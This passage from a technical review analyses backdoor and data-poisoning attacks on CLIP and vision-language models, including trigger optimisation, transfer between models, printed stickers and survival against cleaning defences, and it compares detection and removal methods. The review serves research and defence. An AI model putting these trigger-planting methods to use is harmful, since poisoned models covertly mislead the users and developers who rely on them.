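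The paper reports an average cosine of 0.035 between the two gradients and a largest curvature of 160,000. If the gradients were equally long, the bound would guarantee no increase in the backdoor loss for step sizes up to 2 × 0.035/160,000, or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. The defence used a learning rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, about ten times larger. This comparison is rough because the defence's optimiser rescales its steps and the paper doesn't give the gradients' lengths, but it does mean that nobody has shown that the guarantee covers the fine-tuning in the experiments.

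A defender can also deliberately move the model far from its poisoned state, which a theorem about small steps does not cover. Singh and colleagues' defence rewards the model for producing embeddings that differ from the poisoned model's, up to a set distance, while ordinary CLIP training restores its accuracy.

The flat region is partly an assumption too. In the proof, the curvature of the agreement loss falls to zero as the loss does, which isn't true of losses in general. For example, ½θ² is zero at its minimum, but its curvature there is still 1. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the slope of each error shrinks along with the error. In the measurements, BadCLIP++ does end in a flatter region than BadCLIP, but the maximum curvature of its backdoor loss is 160,000, which is about half of BadCLIP's 327,000 and far from zero.

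The paper gives no estimate of κ, so readers can't check whether the triggered images are close enough for tight alignment. The images form a more compact group in a t-SNE plot, but t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces an embedding space to two dimensions. The gradients are a better test. The researchers compared them only where the triggered images had already clustered near the bananas, and the cosine was positive in 75% of batches. In the other 25%, clean training opposed the backdoor to first order. The average cosine was 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees, so the gradients were almost perpendicular.

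The original BadCLIP fits the theory least well. Its cosine averaged −0.001 and was positive in only 42% of batches, yet its ASR after CleanCLIP was still 89.6%, so a backdoor can evidently persist without aligned gradients.

A simpler explanation may be that clean fine-tuning moves the model back towards the original CLIP, where an optimised patch already resembles a banana and a plain patch doesn't. The missing ASR on the clean model would help to test this. For now, the experiments are much better evidence of persistence than the theorem. The abstract says the theorem gives a "non-increasing upper bound" on the ASR, which is confusing because a persistent backdoor is one whose ASR doesn't fall. The proof actually limits the rise in the backdoor loss.

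### Transfer between models

An attacker may not know which model the victim will train. Liang and colleagues therefore prepared poisoned data with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and used the same data to poison four other models. For this test, they left out the special training losses that attacks such as BadCLIP++ use. The patch and the poisoned examples transferred, but each new model still had to be trained on them.

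The table gives the ASR in per cent. ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL are other models that learn to relate images and text. The researchers prepared the data on the model in the first row, where BadCLIP++ kept its training losses.

| Model | Plain patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 76.0 | 87.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.05 | 89.3 | 98.7 |
| ALBEF | 39.9 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| FLAVA | 51.4 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
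| UniCL | 31.3 | 72.9 | 76.9 |

The plain patch was not optimised on any particular model, so the gap between 0.05% and 98.7% on ViT-B/32, a transformer-based CLIP, does not show that it failed to transfer. It also scored only 0.19% on the ResNet-50 model, where its ASR in zero-shot classification was 97.0%.

The difference comes from the test. These figures are for a linear probe, which uses only image embeddings, and plain patches rarely fool a linear probe on CLIP. But Huang and colleagues showed that plain patches can backdoor a transformer-based CLIP in zero-shot classification.

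These results support the idea that Carlini and Terzis's backdoor sometimes failed against the linear probe because the embeddings of patched images were far from those of real photographs of the target. BadCLIP moves the embeddings of triggered images closer to those of such photographs, and its backdoor works against the probe.

TrojVQA, Walmer and colleagues' attack adapted to CLIP, is a useful comparison because it optimises its patch against a sentence about a banana rather than against photographs. Its attack success rate in the linear probe was only 1.1%. The comparison is imperfect because TrojVQA also uses a trigger word, and a linear probe has no text input.

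The transfer result is useful to an attacker because a patch tuned on one CLIP model also led another encoder, once poisoned, to place triggered images among those of real bananas. ASR may have been highest on the other CLIP model because OpenAI trained both on the same 400 million pairs. The paper's introduction claims an average ASR above 99% across architectures and real-world scenarios, but the four transfer results for BadCLIP++ average 85%.

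The size of BadCLIP's advantage is also uncertain. In 2024, Liang and colleagues reported 99.1% for BadCLIP in a linear probe on the ResNet-50 model, but the later paper reported 76.0%. Neither paper explains the difference.

### Printed triggers

For a physical test, Liang and colleagues printed the triggers as stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packaging. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the angle, distance and lighting, and sometimes covering part of the sticker. The models had been trained only on digital triggers.

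When the patches were printed and photographed, BadCLIP++ had an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.0%, the plain noise patch 17.9% and BadCLIP 0%, although all three had exceeded 96% on digital images. Optimising a patch in the embedding space therefore doesn't by itself make it robust to printing and photography, and may make it more fragile if its effect depends on fine details of colour.

The researchers credit the black-and-white pattern, which should survive printing and blur better than coloured pixels. Random placement during training may also have helped, because BadCLIP's patch was always in the centre. But the plain patch also appeared at random positions and still did badly. No experiment changes only the colours or only the placement, so the cause of the improvement isn't clear.

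The paper also reports the 65.0% without the number of photographs or a breakdown by condition, so it is hard to predict how well the sticker would work elsewhere. It acknowledges that extreme angles, poor lighting and partial covering remain a problem.

### The other attack called BadCLIP

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the name BadCLIP to a different attack, published at the same conference. It targets prompt learning, a cheap way of adapting CLIP to a new task. Instead of describing each class with fixed words such as "a photo of a", the developer trains a small network to produce part of the prompt. In the version under attack, this network, h, makes a new prompt for every image. For an image x and the name cᵢ of class i, the model's score is

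cos( E_image(x), E_text(h(x), cᵢ) )

where E_image and E_text are CLIP's two encoders. The image now influences both sides of the comparison, and the attacker exploits this. They train the trigger and the prompt network together and leave both encoders frozen.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trigger barely changes the image's embedding. But the prompt network's outputs for triggered images collapse into a tight cluster, which shifts the text embeddings enough to make the model predict the target class. Liang and colleagues' attack instead works mainly by moving the image's embedding towards the target.

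Bai and colleagues' trigger covers the whole image, but in Jindal and colleagues' experiments it changes each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, so it is far harder to see than a QR-like square. Bai and colleagues report an ASR above 99% in most of their tests on 11 datasets.

The attacker must control training, for example by being a company that tunes prompts for customers. The backdoor is in the prompt network, so a customer can remove it by discarding that network and using CLIP with ordinary written prompts again.

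## Optimised triggers for models that generate text

BadCLIP's attacker can optimise a patch towards the embeddings of banana captions and photographs. An attacker targeting a VLM that writes text may want it to produce a web link, a false description or a whole paragraph, and no single embedding corresponds to "the answer contains this link". If the image encoder is also frozen, training can't change the embeddings of triggered images.

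However, a trigger can work without resembling the target output if it gives images embeddings that differ clearly from those of clean images. The parts of the model that are trained can then learn to produce any text in response to the triggered images.

In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used this approach on OpenFlamingo, which has a frozen CLIP image encoder. One part of their loss moves the embedding of each triggered image away from those of its clean original and its true caption. The other part makes triggered images resemble one another. The first part mattered much more. With 0.25% of the training examples poisoned, it gave an ASR of 89.0% alone, compared with 16.6% for the second part alone and 96.7% for both together. A plain patch gave 0.7%.

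VL-Trojan can also add a text trigger, which the attacker builds one character at a time. At each step, they try every candidate character and keep the few strings that most change the prompt's encoding. The search needs only the text encoder's outputs, not its gradients.

### Several triggers, each with its own output

*MTAttack* (November 2025) plants several backdoors in one round of fine-tuning, each with its own image trigger and output. In the main tests, the outputs were false descriptions of public figures. With several triggers, the model may detect one but confuse it with another. VL-Trojan's loss doesn't prevent this, because two triggers can both move images far from the clean ones and still put them in the same place.

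The attacker therefore optimises all the triggers together. Each trigger gets a prototype, a point in the encoder's embedding space that the attacker adjusts along with the triggers, and clean images get one too. Write vᵢ for the embedding of an image with trigger i, pᵢ for that trigger's prototype, and p₀ for the clean prototype. The first constraint separates the triggers:

L_separate = −Σᵢ log( exp(cos(vᵢ, pᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, pₖ)) )

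The sum over k includes every prototype, starting with the clean one. With two triggers there are three prototypes, and an image equally similar to all three adds log 3, about 1.10, to the loss. If its similarity is 0.9 to its own prototype, 0.1 to the clean one and 0.2 to the other trigger's, it adds 0.67.

The second constraint anchors each triggered image to its prototype:

L_anchor = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − pᵢ‖²

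The attacker minimises L_separate + λL_anchor, averaged over 1,200 images, with λ set to 0.001. No pixel may change by more than 24 of its 255 brightness levels.

The published formulas seem to be incomplete. Neither contains the embedding of a clean image, so nothing ties the clean prototype to clean images. The optimiser could lower the loss by moving that prototype away from the triggered images without changing those images. The paper also defines an indicator function that doesn't appear in the formula, so a term may be missing.

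The researchers tested three VLMs and adapted older attacks for comparison, for example by using four different overlay pictures or four shifted copies of the same sine wave. The table shows results for four triggers on Flickr-30K, a set of captioned photographs. Each entry gives the ASR in per cent, followed in brackets by the share of outputs that contained the target of a different trigger.

| Trigger | MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
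|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 21.0 (54.8) | 27.9 (69.4) | 7.8 (24.9) |
| Warp | 21.5 (64.2) | 10.0 (31.2) | 24.8 (72.4) |
| Faint overlay | 72.0 (27.3) | 92.4 (7.4) | 45.5 (46.1) |
| VL-Trojan | 75.8 (22.5) | 92.2 (7.7) | 40.8 (46.2) |
| MTAttack | 99.0 (0.2) | 98.1 (1.9) | 95.6 (4.3) |

On LLaVA, about 97% of images with a sine wave produced one of the four targets, but only 28% produced the right one. Guessing among the four would give 25%, so the model had learned to detect the wave but could hardly tell the four versions apart. The warp gave similar results on Qwen.

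The advantage of optimisation depends on the model. On LLaVA, four ordinary overlays came within six percentage points of MTAttack, and with eight triggers the gap was smaller (92.8% against 96.8%). On Qwen, MTAttack's ASR was more than twice that of any other attack. However, the comparison attacks had erratic results on Qwen. With a single trigger, VL-Trojan had an ASR of 4.0% on Flickr-30K and 99.5% on COCO, which suggests that something other than trigger quality affected its results.

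Either constraint alone worked nearly as well as both together. With four triggers on LLaVA, tested on COCO, the ASR was 98.8% with only the separating term, 98.5% with only the anchoring term, and 99.4% with both. The anchoring term doesn't explicitly separate the triggers, but their prototypes may stay apart because they start in different places.

The best evidence that a trigger needn't resemble its target is that the same triggers worked with new targets. The researchers kept the four triggers they had made for the public figures and trained new Qwen models to associate them with road signs, harmful instructions or web links. The ASR stayed between 94.6% and 96.8%. An attacker can therefore prepare the triggers first and choose the outputs later, at any point before poisoning the data.

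The triggers are not especially faint. If every pixel moved by the full 24 levels, PSNR would be about 20.5 decibels, well below the 27.8 of FreqDoor's default setting. Lowering the limit to 16 levels reduced the ASR on Qwen from 95.6% to 91.8%, so the attacker could make the trigger fainter with only a modest loss of ASR.

### A trigger that carries the meaning of the output

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (August 2026) removes the need to choose the outputs before training. The attacker plants a rule that makes the model describe any small picture in the corner of an image and ignore the rest. After training, the attacker can get a new description by inserting a new picture. The paper calls this a "programmable backdoor".

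To plant the rule, the attacker pastes a different small picture into the top left corner of each poisoned image and replaces the image's caption with a description of the small picture. In the main experiments, these pictures measured 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of a training image. Because the pictures and captions vary, the model can't succeed by memorising one pattern. It can already describe pictures, so it only has to learn which part of the image to describe.

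A visible picture in the corner would give the attack away, so the attacker replaces it with noise that has nearly the same effect on an image encoder. Let x be any host image, t a small picture that shows what the attacker wants the model to describe, and Φ a public image encoder. The attacker looks for noise d that minimises the average over many host images of

‖Φ(x + d) − Φ(x with t pasted in)‖

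with no pixel changing by more than a set limit. The noise covers only the corner. An alternative version uses an opaque patch with no limit on its pixels, plus a term that rewards it for looking unlike t. If the attacker has a caption in mind but no matching picture, an image generator can make one.

This trigger is content-dependent because its meaning determines the output. For example, a hidden pig produces a description of a pig. The trigger is also model-optimised because the attacker computes the noise from an encoder's parameters. But it depends on the content of the desired output, not the host image, so the attacker can add the same noise to every photograph to produce a given caption, unlike with the warp or FreqDoor.

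The researchers tested the attack with small pictures not used in training. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption was close in meaning to the target, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between their sentence embeddings. The table gives the ASR on Flickr8k in per cent.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible picture | 92.0 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
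| Noise, limit 8/255 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| Noise, limit 16/255 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Optimised patch | 87.7 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Small picture shown alone | 90.0 | 85.7 | 88.3 |

The last row shows roughly the best ASR an attacker could expect, since even a model given only the small picture doesn't always describe it closely enough to count. With noise limited to 16/255, the ASR was four to eight percentage points lower. Halving the limit to 8/255 lowered it by another 17 or 18 points. The drop was larger, from 83.7% to 53.7%, when the researchers started from 200 arbitrary captions and generated the pictures themselves.

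A clean model described the visible picture 43.3% of the time, so much of that trigger's success would have happened without the backdoor. The hidden versions produced the target in at most 2% of tests on the clean model, so nearly all of their success comes from the backdoor.

The attack works better if the attacker slightly blurs the corner before adding the noise, presumably because the original details then interfere less. The pixel limits don't count this blurring. In a test with one hidden picture of a pig, noise optimised on 80 images, and new host photographs, blurring raised the ASR from 42.3% to 92.2% at 8/255 and from 64.8% to 95.0% at 16/255. Adding blur at 8/255 helped more than raising the limit to 16/255 without blur. The paper's appendix labels the 86.0% for LLaVA "blur", so the main results seem to include it. A viewer might notice the blurred corner even if the noise is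 invisible.

The researchers also tested older attacks on a target absent from the poisoned data. MTAttack's ASR was 100% on its training targets and 0% on the new one, as its design implies, because its triggers have no meaning until training links them to an output. The ASR of IAG, the attack on object location that generates a trigger from a text description, fell from 98.0% to 49.7%. The programmable backdoor's ASR, with a limit of 16/255, fell only from 90.6% to 86.0%.

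A general rule may also be easier to activate by accident. Screenshots, news graphics and video calls often have a small picture in one corner, and a backdoored model might describe the inset instead of the scene. Scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed after poisoning, but those benchmarks don't test insets separately.

### When the user's pictures look different

An attacker who poisons data often doesn't know what images users will submit. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how well triggers work when those images differ from the poisoned data. They sorted ten attacks into fixed, content-aware and model-optimised families, which they called "static", "content-aware" and "model-adaptive".

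Researchers used an image generator to redraw training pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style, then poisoned 5% of them. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on the redrawn pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO in per cent.

| Trigger | Family | Expressionist training | Realist training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint overlay | Fixed | 99.2 | 98.4 |
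| Small patch | Fixed | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Low-frequency change | Content-aware | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Warp | Content-aware | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Separate pattern for each image | Content-aware and optimised | 32.7 | 7.5 |
| Dual-key patch | Model-optimised | 97.4 | 39.9 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers survive best when they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular kind of image or model. The overlay's results and the failure of the content-aware warp support this. But the plain patch, which doesn't depend on image or model either, did far worse than Walmer and colleagues' optimised patch in both styles.

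The most robust text triggers in the study came from GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a six-character GCG trigger had an attack success rate above 99%, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary trigger of the same length. The researchers attribute the difference to special symbols that rarely appear in training data. Being distinctive therefore seems to matter more than being independent of a model, and optimisation can make a trigger more distinctive.

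The patch's ASR also recovered, staying high when redrawn pictures made up as much as 90% of the training data and the rest came from the original set. An attacker may therefore need only a modest number of images like the user's.

The study measures how much of an attack survives with a score called ASR-G. The reported values fit the ASR after training on altered data divided by the ASR after training on the original data, capped at 1. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order and would give a perfect score to any attack that got worse.) Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even for a weak attack. The attack with a separate pattern for each image scored 0.61 after Expressionist training, although it succeeded on only 32.7% of photographs.

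MABA builds on these findings. Its image trigger is a yellow oval, blended at half strength over the parts of the picture that most influence the model's answer. Its text trigger puts unusual symbols around important words. The pattern is fixed, but its position depends on the input.

MABA raised the patch's average ASR-G from 0.318 to 0.682, according to the study. The individual scores in the same table show a similar gain, averaging 0.27 and 0.61. Most of the gain came from OpenFlamingo and a related model, Otter. On BLIP-2, MABA scored only 0.21 and 0.26 in the two styles, and the plain patch is listed at 0.94 in one of them, which is either a misprint or a large exception. The faint overlay averaged about 0.99 across all three models, so MABA's main claimed advantage over it is concealment, although MABA's half-transparent yellow oval is fairly conspicuous.

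The abstract also reports an ASR above 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 700 of the 350,000 training examples in that test. The plain patch, the overlay and the low-frequency trigger reached similar ASRs in the same test, so the result is better evidence that large training sets offer little protection than it is that MABA is unusually efficient.

MTAttack reports a milder test, with triggers optimised on Flickr-30K and applied to COCO. With four triggers, the ASR was at least 98% on all three models. Both datasets contain ordinary photographs, and Liang and colleagues had found that moving between them made little difference even to older attacks. Nobody has shown that MTAttack's triggers would still work after a change of artistic style.

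### Fitting a trigger to one model

The domain experiments mostly changed the images and kept the model the same, so they provide little evidence about how a trigger made for one model works on another. *VL-Trojan* tests this more directly. The researchers made image triggers with four versions of CLIP and used them to poison OpenFlamingo, whose encoder is ViT-L/14. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

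| Encoder used to make the trigger | Image trigger only | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's) | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 | 97.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.7 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.6 | 99.8 |

The image trigger could fail completely with the wrong encoder, even though all four encoders were versions of CLIP. Adding the text trigger restored the attack. Two of the image triggers did almost nothing alone, so the text trigger probably accounted for nearly all of the combined attack's effect.

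The BadCLIP++ trigger transferred between models much more successfully, but the victim models' encoders were trained on the poisoned data and could learn to recognise the patch. OpenFlamingo's encoder could not, because it was frozen. Tailoring a trigger to an encoder therefore helps most when the encoder is frozen, but that is also when a wrong guess about the encoder weakens the attack most.

The attacker often doesn't have to guess which encoder a VLM uses, because many VLMs use a public one unchanged, as *MTAttack* assumes. An attacker who is unsure can optimise against several encoders at once. With this method, the programmable backdoor's patch had an ASR between 80.7% and 82.3% on LLaVA, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, and its noise had one between 74.3% and 80.3%. These rates are a few points below the best results for individual models, but the same trigger works on all three.

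### AnyDoor and the limits of the word "backdoor"

AnyDoor also optimises an image pattern for a VLM, but it leaves the training data and the weights alone. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, compute one change that works on many images. With that change present, the model should answer ordinary questions as before but produce the attacker's text when a question contains a trigger word. Write A(x) for the altered image, q for a question, q + t for the question with the trigger word, f for the model and y* for the attacker's text. They minimise the average of

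L(f(A(x), q + t), y*) + L(f(A(x), q), f(x, q))

The first term of the loss makes the trigger work, and the second keeps other answers close to the originals. The attacker calculates gradients through the whole VLM, so they can optimise directly for a string of text instead of a substitute target in the embedding space.

On LLaVA-1.5, a patterned border six pixels wide, optimised on 40 image-question pairs, produced the exact target text for 89.5% to 95.5% of triggered questions, depending on the dataset. Answers to untriggered questions also changed. On VQAv2, their BLEU overlap with the original answers was 45.1 out of 100, though the new answers may still have been correct. The trigger was imprecise, since typing "sudo" instead of the trigger word "SUDO" still worked 59.5% of the time.

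Lu and colleagues call this a backdoor because it separates preparation from activation. They imagine an attacker sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera. The robot then works more or less normally until someone says the trigger word, perhaps days later. With an ordinary adversarial image, the harm happens as soon as the model processes the image. Later work has adopted this wider meaning of "backdoor". *BadTemplate* (2026), which presents another training-free attack, divides backdoors into training-time and test-time kinds.

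One argument against calling AnyDoor a backdoor attack is that the model itself contains no backdoor. Removing the sticker removes the attack, and a search of the weights or the training data would find nothing. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors as persistent vulnerabilities that attackers introduce during training, tuning or adaptation, which would exclude AnyDoor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses techniques from universal adversarial attacks, which apply one change to many inputs.

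The narrower definition is more useful to a defender because it shows where to look. With AnyDoor, that is the camera or whatever else keeps adding the pattern. In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues use an altered image to activate a text backdoor that someone has already trained into the model. There, the place to look is the model, because removing the backdoor would leave the image with nothing to activate.

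## Removing and detecting all three families in the same CLIP model

Most of the attack success rates so far come from separate experiments with different models, targets and poisoning rates. Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ and 12 earlier attacks on the same ResNet-50 CLIP, again with a poisoning rate of 0.3% and "banana" as the target, and then tried 19 defences. This is the most direct comparison of the three families, although the same researchers also designed its two strongest attacks, BadCLIP and BadCLIP++.

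### Clean fine-tuning

The defender in these tests trains the whole suspect model on 100,000 clean pairs, ten times over. Ordinary fine-tuning uses CLIP's usual loss. CleanCLIP adds a term for each modality on its own. For images, let vᵢ be the embedding of image i and vᵢ′ that of an altered copy, such as a cropped one. The term is

L_images = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(s(vᵢ, vᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, vⱼ′)/τ) )

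The loss term for images is small when each image is closer to its own copy than to copies of other images. Captions have a similar term. A patch works by giving unrelated images nearly the same embedding, so training the encoder to keep images apart should weaken the patch. The effect is indirect because the clean images carry no patches.

CleanerCLIP adds artificial examples to CleanCLIP. In each round it draws 200 clean pairs, recombines their content into matching and non-matching examples, and trains the model to tell them apart. This is meant to break the link between the trigger and the meaning of the target.

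The table gives the ASR in per cent. INACTIVE is an attack that learns a faint change to the image.

| Family | Attack | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Plain patch | 97.0 | 64.5 | 17.1 | 38.8 |
| Fixed | Faint overlay | 99.6 | 57.9 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Fixed | Sine wave | 89.5 | 80.4 | 30.9 | 15.0 |
| Content-aware | WaNet | 98.4 | 32.5 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
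| Content-aware | SSBA | 50.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Model-optimised | INACTIVE | 92.4 | 56.3 | 16.3 | 37.0 |
| Model-optimised | TrojVQA | 98.3 | 84.5 | 44.3 | 9.2 |
| Model-optimised | BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 1.6 |
| Model-optimised | BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 96.3 |

Making the trigger depend on the image did not help it survive. WaNet and SSBA both survived less well than the plain patch under all three kinds of fine-tuning. They were designed for a different problem, defeating defences that reconstruct a shared trigger.

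Optimising a trigger didn't guarantee that it would survive removal either. INACTIVE behaved almost exactly like a plain patch, but BadCLIP, which optimises its patch towards both captions and photographs of bananas, lost only nine percentage points to CleanCLIP. The attacker's choice of objective seems to matter more than whether they optimise the trigger at all. TrojVQA's result is in between, but it is hard to interpret because the paper's appendix describes the patch only as a "predefined template".

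When the attacker doesn't control training, BadCLIP++'s attack success rate (ASR) falls to 81.1% after CleanCLIP, below BadCLIP's 89.6%, probably because BadCLIP++ uses blended captions. When Liang and colleagues gave the original BadCLIP blended captions, its ASR after CleanCLIP fell to 24.0%. An attacker who can only poison data therefore has to choose between captions that look less suspicious and a backdoor that is harder to remove.

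CleanCLIP also lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor from 59.7% to 55.4%, so a defender who cleans every model as a precaution loses about four points each time.

The CleanerCLIP results are less certain. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same type of CLIP at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They measured an ASR of 0.45% for the plain patch and 17.9% for BadCLIP, which reverses the order in the table. But their CleanCLIP figures for the patch, the overlay and BadCLIP match those of Liang and colleagues to two decimal places. Two separate experiments at different poisoning rates would be very unlikely to agree that closely, so I would count the two sets of figures as one measurement.

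The BadCLIP++ abstract says that the ASR stays above 99.90% under all 19 defences. The paper's results contradict this. Eleven of the defences only detect poisoned pairs, models or inputs, so they have no ASR. Of the other eight, four left the ASR above 99.90%, and four left it at 98.7%, 97.1%, 96.3% and 0.4%.

### Linear classifiers and image search

Most of the backdoors failed with a linear probe, even without cleaning. On ImageNet, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% for WaNet and SSBA, 0.2% for the plain patch and 76.0% for BadCLIP.

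BadCLIP's advantage did not hold on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, where the target was apparently "dog", BadCLIP reached only 8.1%, compared with 23.4% for the plain patch and 30.8% for WaNet. BadCLIP++ was still the strongest, at 47.8%.

The gap was wider in image search. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning on COCO, the attacker's target ranked first for 0.4% of triggered queries with the patch, 2.0% with TrojVQA, 58.9% with BadCLIP and 96.6% with BadCLIP++.

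### Why VL-Trojan failed here

VL-Trojan had an ASR of only 2.7% in this comparison, before any defence. In *BackdoorVLM*, the same attack made LLaVA refuse requests 100% of the time. The text trigger partly explains the difference. There, a word in the prompt activated the backdoor without the image, but zero-shot classification with CLIP has no user prompt that could contain a trigger word.

The task is also different. VL-Trojan's image trigger mainly moves embeddings away from those of clean images, which is enough for a VLM's language model to learn from. In CLIP, that separation doesn't help, because a triggered image's embedding must be close to the text embedding of "banana".

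This still doesn't explain why VL-Trojan did so much worse than a plain patch, which isn't optimised towards bananas either. Liang and colleagues describe their version of VL-Trojan as a highlighted graphic, usually in the lower left corner, which doesn't sound much like the original. Their version also reduced clean accuracy to 54.6% before any defence, while every other attack left it above 58%. The adaptation to CLIP probably went wrong, so the 2.7% is weak evidence about optimised triggers in general.

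### Checking a finished model

DECREE tests whether an image encoder contains a backdoor, without using labels or training data. It searches for a mask and pattern that make the embeddings of many different images similar, and penalises large masks. DECREE flags the encoder if the resulting mask is much smaller than those found for clean encoders.

It flagged 80% of models with the plain patch, 100% with the overlay, 50% with WaNet and 20% with SSBA. Among the optimised triggers, it flagged 40% for TrojVQA, 30% for BadCLIP and 10% for BadCLIP++. It flagged no clean models. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten models per attack, so the difference between BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ may be just two models.

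The low figure for BadCLIP++ is surprising, since its loss pulls triggered images together. This may be because the optimised patch already has some of this effect in a clean CLIP. Poisoning would then change the encoder less, leaving a smaller difference from clean encoders for DECREE to detect.

SEER, another detector, searches for an image trigger and a target text together. It flagged every VL-Trojan model, but only 20% of BadCLIP++ models and 10% of clean ones. The VL-Trojan backdoor hardly worked, so a detector can evidently flag an altered model even when the alteration isn't useful to the attacker.

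Liang and colleagues also tested five detectors that check each image as the model receives it, and concluded that BadCLIP++ reduced all of them to roughly random guessing. The results in the appendix don't support this for BDetCLIP, which compares an image's similarity to relevant and irrelevant descriptions of each class. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 17.4% on BadCLIP++ and 18.0% on the plain patch. Random guessing would score about 30%, because 30% of the images had triggers.

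These scores are close to the lowest possible. A detector that ranked every triggered image below every clean one would score

1 + (0.7/0.3) ln 0.7 ≈ 16.8%

A defender can reverse a ranking that is almost perfectly backwards, so it is as useful as an almost perfect one. The paper also describes low BDetCLIP values as suspicious, so we would expect a reversed score. If the figures are correct, BDetCLIP detects BadCLIP++ about as well as it detects a plain patch.

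### Reconstructing the trigger and removing it

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) repairs the model using a reconstructed trigger. The defender has the suspect model and a small set of clean images, but doesn't have the poisoned data or know the target.

The defender starts by looking for the target. They compute one small change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, and compare the model's answers with and without it. The suspected target is

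y* = arg max over y of [ P_changed(y) − P_clean(y) ]

where P is the share of images that the model assigns to class y. Suppose "banana" rises from 0.1% of answers to 20% and no other class gains more than two points. Banana is then the suspect. This works because a backdoor makes the target unusually easy to reach, even for changes that look nothing like the trigger.

Next, the defender searches for a mask and pattern that move images towards the text "banana". The loss also rewards a small mask, a triggered image that looks like the original, and an embedding that stays near the original's. These terms should steer the search towards a trigger an attacker might have used and away from an obvious picture of a banana.

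Finally, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and finds the layers and neurons whose activity changes most. They fine-tune only those neurons, so that each responds the same way with and without the trigger. Another loss term keeps the similarities between clean images and texts at their earlier values.

InverTune reduced BadCLIP's attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, using a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods needed. Clean accuracy averaged 55.0% over six attacks, so the loss of accuracy is similar to CleanCLIP's. The abstract reports an average reduction of 97.87 points against leading attacks, but that is the reduction for BadCLIP alone. The average over all six attacks on ImageNet was 89.88 points.

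The mask and pattern describe a fixed trigger, so they can't reproduce WaNet's warp. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that InverTune cut WaNet's ASR to 0.1%. The reconstruction probably doesn't need to match the real trigger closely, as long as it activates some of the same neurons. A more serious limitation is that the defender compares answers over a list of classes. CLIP can match images with any text, so an attacker could choose a target that isn't on the list.

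### Training safely on poisoned data

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are designed to stop the backdoor from forming. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions and periodically pairs images with the most similar captions in the pool instead of their own. A dog image with a trigger patch is then often paired with a caption about a dog. SafeCLIP first trains on images and captions separately, then sorts the pairs into safe and risky by how well they match. Only the safe pairs contribute to CLIP's usual loss.

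Three studies of RoCLIP disagree sharply. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | Liang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 91.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Faint overlay | 88.8 | 51.4 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 63.5 | 13.4 | 0.7 |
| BadCLIP | 90.1 | not tested | 47.2 |

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch, as RoCLIP's designers intended, while Liang and colleagues started from OpenAI's pretrained model. Chen and colleagues seem to have applied the defence much more forcefully, since their clean accuracy with the patch fell to 40.4%, against 57.9% for Liang and colleagues. BadCLIP was the hardest or nearly the hardest of these triggers to remove in every test.

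SafeCLIP was the only one of the 19 defences that removed BadCLIP++, cutting its ASR to 0.4%. Liang and colleagues dismiss it because clean accuracy fell to 15.2%. But Huang and colleagues found that a CLIP trained from scratch with SafeCLIP was as accurate as one trained normally (17.2% against 17.0%). The loss that Liang and colleagues saw may come from applying SafeCLIP to a finished model. For a developer who starts from scratch, the bigger problem is that SafeCLIP left the overlay with an ASR of 53.6%.

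The gap between BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ is largest under UBT, a defense that flags suspicious image-text pairs and makes the model unlearn them. UBT cut the attack success rates of the patch, WaNet and BadCLIP to almost zero, but BadCLIP++ still succeeded 98.7% of the time.

### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

A developer can also remove poisoned pairs before training the final model. Huang and colleagues first train CLIP on the untrusted data, including the poisoned pairs, and use it to embed every image. They then compare each image with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs.

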